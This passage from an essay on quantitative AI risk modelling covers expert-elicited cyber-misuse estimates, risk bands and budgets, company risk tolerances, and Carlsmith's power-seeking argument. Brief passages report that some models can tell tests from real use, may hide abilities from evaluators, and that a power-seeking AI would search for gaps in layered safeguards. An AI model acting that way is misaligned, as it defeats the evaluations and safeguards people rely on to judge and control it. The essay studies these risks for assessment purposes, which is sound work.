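The analysts first choose scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. Their categories allow 560 combinations, and they discard the implausible and uncommon ones. They then divide each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes. Multiplying these factors gives the expected damage per year. To model the chance of success, they break an attempt into stages, all of which the attacker must complete.

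How finely to divide a stage is a matter of judgement. Small pieces are easier to estimate and show more clearly where a defence would help. But an expert who judges a whole stage can allow for unlisted routes, which a detailed model omits. Experts may also picture different routes when they estimate the pieces, so the combined figure may not match any attack that could really happen.

Next, the analysts estimate each factor for a world without AI, using incident reports, crime statistics and expert review. They tested the review by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert, who objected to all three.

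The analysts estimate the effect of AI using benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing AI systems. They choose about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they ask experts how likely an attacker would be to complete a given stage with an AI system that could reliably do that task but nothing harder. The experts give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. They then discuss their reasons as a group and revise their answers. Because the resulting curve relates benchmark performance to probability, analysts can reuse it when a better system appears.

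To include the experts' uncertainty in the final estimate, a computer fits a probability distribution to each answer. It picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and calculates the yearly damage. It repeats this many times and reports the spread of the results. Each run uses only one expert so that the person's general optimism or pessimism affects every factor. If the computer mixed experts within a run, their biases would partly offset each other and the damage estimate would look more certain than it is.

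The ranges describe uncertainty about average values, so they tend to miss rare but enormous losses. Murray and colleagues expect the method to underestimate the total where such losses matter, and recommend modelling them separately.

An invented example shows what such a model can provide.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Increase | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 | 1.2 times | 18% |
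| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 25 | 1.25 times | 22% |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% | 1.5 times | 41% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 | 1.2 times | 18% |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $54 million | 2.7 times | 100% |

Each share is the logarithm of that factor's increase divided by the logarithm of the total increase. If there were really 1,000 groups to begin with, and AI still increased their number by a fifth, both damage figures would be ten times too low, but the ratio of 2.7 between them and all the shares would still be right. Relative insights about AI are therefore possible in principle, provided the errors change both figures by the same factor.

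### Results for cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, including phishing, ransomware, attacks on infrastructure and espionage. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. A single scenario required up to 50 estimates from each expert per round, so the experts assessed only one, ransomware attacks on small firms. For the other eight, the researchers had a large language model (LLM), Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five imaginary experts. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

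Where both groups assessed the same scenario, the human experts expected AI to raise the total risk by much more than the LLM did, in some cases by over ten times as much. The experts also differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. An expert whose estimate is far from the group's average should usually give a wide range, but the correlation between distance from the average and width of the range varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38.

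The relative findings were mixed:

- In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected damage above the level without AI.
- A system able to do every task in the benchmarks raised it further.
- None of the four factors was the main cause of the increase across scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest.
- A few stages of an attack seemed to benefit most from AI, but the same stage could matter greatly in one scenario and show a negative effect in another.

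Which step matters most therefore depends on the kind of attack. If this finding is right, it gives defenders a reason not to spend everything on one supposedly decisive step.

AI appeared to lower the risk in only two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms. The LLM's output attributed this to the AI tools of the time hindering attackers, but the fall was partly an artefact of how the estimates were spread. The estimates without AI often had long upper tails, which raise an average. The LLM gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges for the world with AI, so the average could fall even if the best guess stayed the same. A comparison loses much of its advantage when analysts estimate its two sides in different ways.

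The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions but think the results can help with "relative and directional analysis such as risk prioritization". This is the nuclear practitioners' view, applied to a new field after a single round of studies. The gap between the human experts and the LLM strongly supports the advice about the totals. The rankings have much weaker support, because in eight scenarios they come from an LLM whose answers nobody had compared with a human panel's.

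### Bands instead of point estimates

Another response to poor data is to ask for less precision. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework called "PRA for AI". Assessors work through a list of the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular subjects, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths forward from the system to possible harms, and backward from harms to the features that would make them possible. They then assign each harm a likelihood band and a severity band, record their evidence and assumptions, and combine the results in a report card.

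The bands are coarse, typically a power of ten wide. This is more honest than writing 3.7% when nobody can tell 1% from 10%. But a band is still an absolute estimate, and it is wrong if the error is larger than the band. Multiplying bands also widens them quickly. Murray and colleagues report that one of the framework's suggested formulas calculates the probability of harm as the chance that a capability exists, times the chance that someone misuses it, times the chance that the misuse causes harm. If each lies between 1% and 10%, the product lies between one in a million and one in a thousand.

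Bands also limit rankings, because two harms in the same band can't be ranked against each other. Harms in different bands can be, but their order depends on assessors applying the scale in the same way, which the two organisations in the hydrogen station exercise did not do. Wisakanto and colleagues try to make scoring consistent by giving reference examples for each level. If assessors still disagree, their written reasons let a reviewer see why.

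### Risk budgets and company limits

If analysts could divide an AI system's risk among its parts, a regulator could limit the risk from each part, much as aviation regulators divide an allowance among an aircraft's failure conditions. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, November 2026) proposes risk budgets for three components: datasets, hardware and models. A program monitors the system in use, continually updates its estimate of the risk from each component, and restricts components to keep the total risk within the total budget.

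The sum is hard to interpret. Suppose a harm requires both a dataset containing dangerous knowledge and a model capable of using it. Removing either would prevent the harm, so a Fussell-Vesely calculation would attribute all of the risk to each. A budget has to split the risk between them, but nothing about the system determines whether the split should be 50–50 or 90–10. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that their division is operational, not causal, and that behaviour alone may not identify each component's contribution. They prove that the system will stay within its budget under stated assumptions, but someone must first decide how to measure harm and how large the budget should be.

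AI companies have mostly not set clear limits on the risk they would accept. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria taken largely from older high-risk industries. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, meaning the largest probability and severity of harm it would accept. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable conditions. Without a measurable limit, a company could calculate its total risk accurately and still be unable to judge whether that risk is acceptable.

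Several companies instead measure risk relative to their competitors, which gives a relative result where an absolute one is needed. If every company promises only to add no more risk than its rivals already have, the industry's total risk can keep rising without anyone breaking a promise. Stelling and colleagues warn that such commitments could let standards weaken collectively.

### A known list of failures

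For reactors, practitioners' trust in rankings depends on conditions that AI may not meet. In September 2026 Jackson and colleagues published the problems that 22 experts had raised at a workshop on AI risk modelling. As in the nuclear reviews, a few people worked on several of the documents. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI co-wrote the workshop paper, both papers on the quantitative method and the review of company policies. Anna Katariina Wisakanto also worked on the workshop paper. The workshop paper's account of the weaknesses of such models is more credible because it comes partly from the people who build them.

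Reactor analysts start from a list of initiating events that took decades to compile, and even so they once overlooked the importance of fire. General-purpose AI systems have no comparable list, because people can use them for almost anything. Cyber analysts have a standard catalogue of attack stages, but the workshop participants knew of no equivalent for chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation or loss of control.

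They concluded that many current models give only a lower bound on total risk, which can show that a system is too dangerous but not that it is safe enough. A company can still rank the scenarios it listed, and may find phishing at the top, but the ranking does not cover dangers it left out. Before-and-after comparisons can also mislead. If a new safeguard stops one kind of misuse and attackers switch to an unlisted kind, the model shows a reduction in risk that did not happen.

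### Failure data for the parts

Engineers can count how often a power plant's pumps and breakers fail, but, as Wisakanto and colleagues point out, nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. Analysts instead have to rely mainly on benchmarks, expert opinion and incident reports. Even the success rates of ordinary cyberattacks are poorly known, because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often hide attacks.

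Tests of whole systems can supply some data. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) pairs a score for worrying behaviour with failure rates in contained simulations. The researchers tested 13 AI models on five scenarios for each kind of risk, with 20 versions of each scenario. A model that never failed in 20 cases could still have a true failure rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. Such a test can distinguish a model that fails often from one that seldom does, but it cannot estimate the small probabilities that a calculation of total risk may need.

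Test data are best used to compare two versions of a system on the same tests, as long as the systems behave the same way in tests as in real use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some models can now tell tests from real use. If a newer version is better at recognising tests, it may appear safer without being safer. The report also lists detailed threat modelling and uncertainty estimates among the main gaps in the evidence on loss of control.

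### Independent safeguards

Companies protect AI systems in layers. They may train a model to refuse harmful requests, filter its answers and monitor its users. Suppose three safeguards each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three fail once in 1,000 attempts. If one in ten of each safeguard's failures has a cause that disables all three, such as a trick that works against every layer built on the same model, they all fail about once in 93 attempts.

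The error affects comparisons as well as the total. Adding a fourth such safeguard would cut the risk by 90% if failures were independent, but by only 6% if the shared cause also disabled the new safeguard.

The steps in an AI risk model can share causes that machinery lacks. A power-seeking AI system would look for any gap in its safeguards, whereas a radioactive spill is hard to contain but, as Carlsmith observes, isn't trying to spread. The workshop participants noted that an AI system's abilities tend to improve together, so a system that helps attackers with an early stage of an attack will probably help with later ones. Most current risk models nevertheless treat their parameters as independent. Modelling the dependencies is laborious because ten parameters form 45 pairs.

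Murray and colleagues identify the tests as another shared cause of error. If evaluators fail to bring out a model's full abilities, or the model hides them, the risk estimate will be too low in every scenario that uses the results. They expect uncertainty about this problem to outweigh uncertainty about any other parameter.

### A system that stays the same

Reactors usually change slowly enough for a PRA to remain useful for years. AI companies release new models every few months and give existing ones new tools, while attackers and defenders adapt to each other. As a result, an estimate of total risk can be out of date before publication.

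The ranking can become outdated just as quickly. In the cyber models, the LLM often described narrow bottlenecks that held attackers back until AI became good enough to remove them. Once AI removes a bottleneck, another stage limits the attack, and a defender who follows the old ranking protects the wrong stage. The workshop participants therefore favoured updating models after important changes, such as the release of a much more capable system, rather than only on fixed dates.

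A before-and-after comparison is more reliable inside the model, where an analyst can change one input and hold the rest constant. It is harder to check the result against real events. If a model predicts that AI will double successful attacks, and the recorded number doubles, the cause might be AI, weaker defences or better reporting. Murray and colleagues hope to test their predictions in controlled studies that compare people working with and without AI.

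### Errors that cancel

In AI risk models, errors are most likely to cancel when the same experts compare two safeguards within one scenario, because both estimates use the same number of attackers and the same damage per attack. They are least likely to cancel when the comparison is between different kinds of scenarios, such as fraud and loss of control. Analysts can start from pre-AI records when estimating fraud, but they have no such baseline for loss of control.

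The ransomware scenario provides rare evidence of the errors. The LLM's probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts' figures, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Errors in only some factors can change how the factors rank. Suppose the human experts think AI doubles the number of attackers and makes each attempt 1.5 times as likely to succeed. The number of attackers then accounts for 63% of the increase. If the LLM agrees about the chance of success but its estimate of the number of attackers with AI is 40% lower, the number of attackers accounts for only 31% of the increase, and the chance of success becomes the larger factor.

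Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models on different assumptions. Two models might give very different estimates of yearly damage and still rank the same safeguard above another, which Jackson and colleagues regard as a good sign. The shared ranking is better evidence than one model's result, but only if the models are really different. Two models that use the same benchmarks and the same LLM may share a mistake, as users of the Dutch guidelines for chemical plants could.

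### Finding where people disagree

Defenders of these models reply that people who state a number for each step can find out exactly where they disagree, even if the total and the ranking are wrong. Murray and colleagues give this as a main reason for publishing uncertain figures in their cyber study. Carlsmith also hoped mainly to make debate more productive, rather than to promote a particular number.

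His six steps show that this can work. The table compares his probabilities with the medians of the superforecasters who considered the same argument.

| Part of the argument | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 1–4 together: power-seeking AI does over $1 trillion of damage | 14% | 10% | 1.4 |
| Step 5: this leads to permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 8 |
| Step 6: the disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.4 |
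| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% | 26 |

The two sides nearly agree that AI could do enormous damage by seeking power, and disagree mostly about whether people would then regain control. From the totals alone, a reader might instead think the superforecasters doubted that powerful AI would arrive or that it would misbehave.

The superforecasters and Carlsmith roughly agree on the first four steps combined because two differences nearly offset each other. The superforecasters' figures imply about a 40% chance that the first three steps happen, nearly twice Carlsmith's 21%, but they gave step 4 only a 25% chance, compared with his 65%. These differences are visible only in a model with separate steps.

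Locating a disagreement does not settle it, however. In the adversarial collaboration described earlier, members of the two groups spent a median of 80 and 31 hours and could summarise each other's arguments well. The organisers looked for events by 2030 that would bring the groups' estimates closer together. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that one of the best questions they found was expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between a typical pair. Carlsmith and the superforecasters may face the same difficulty, since the clearest evidence about whether people can regain control would come from a disaster in which they had lost it.
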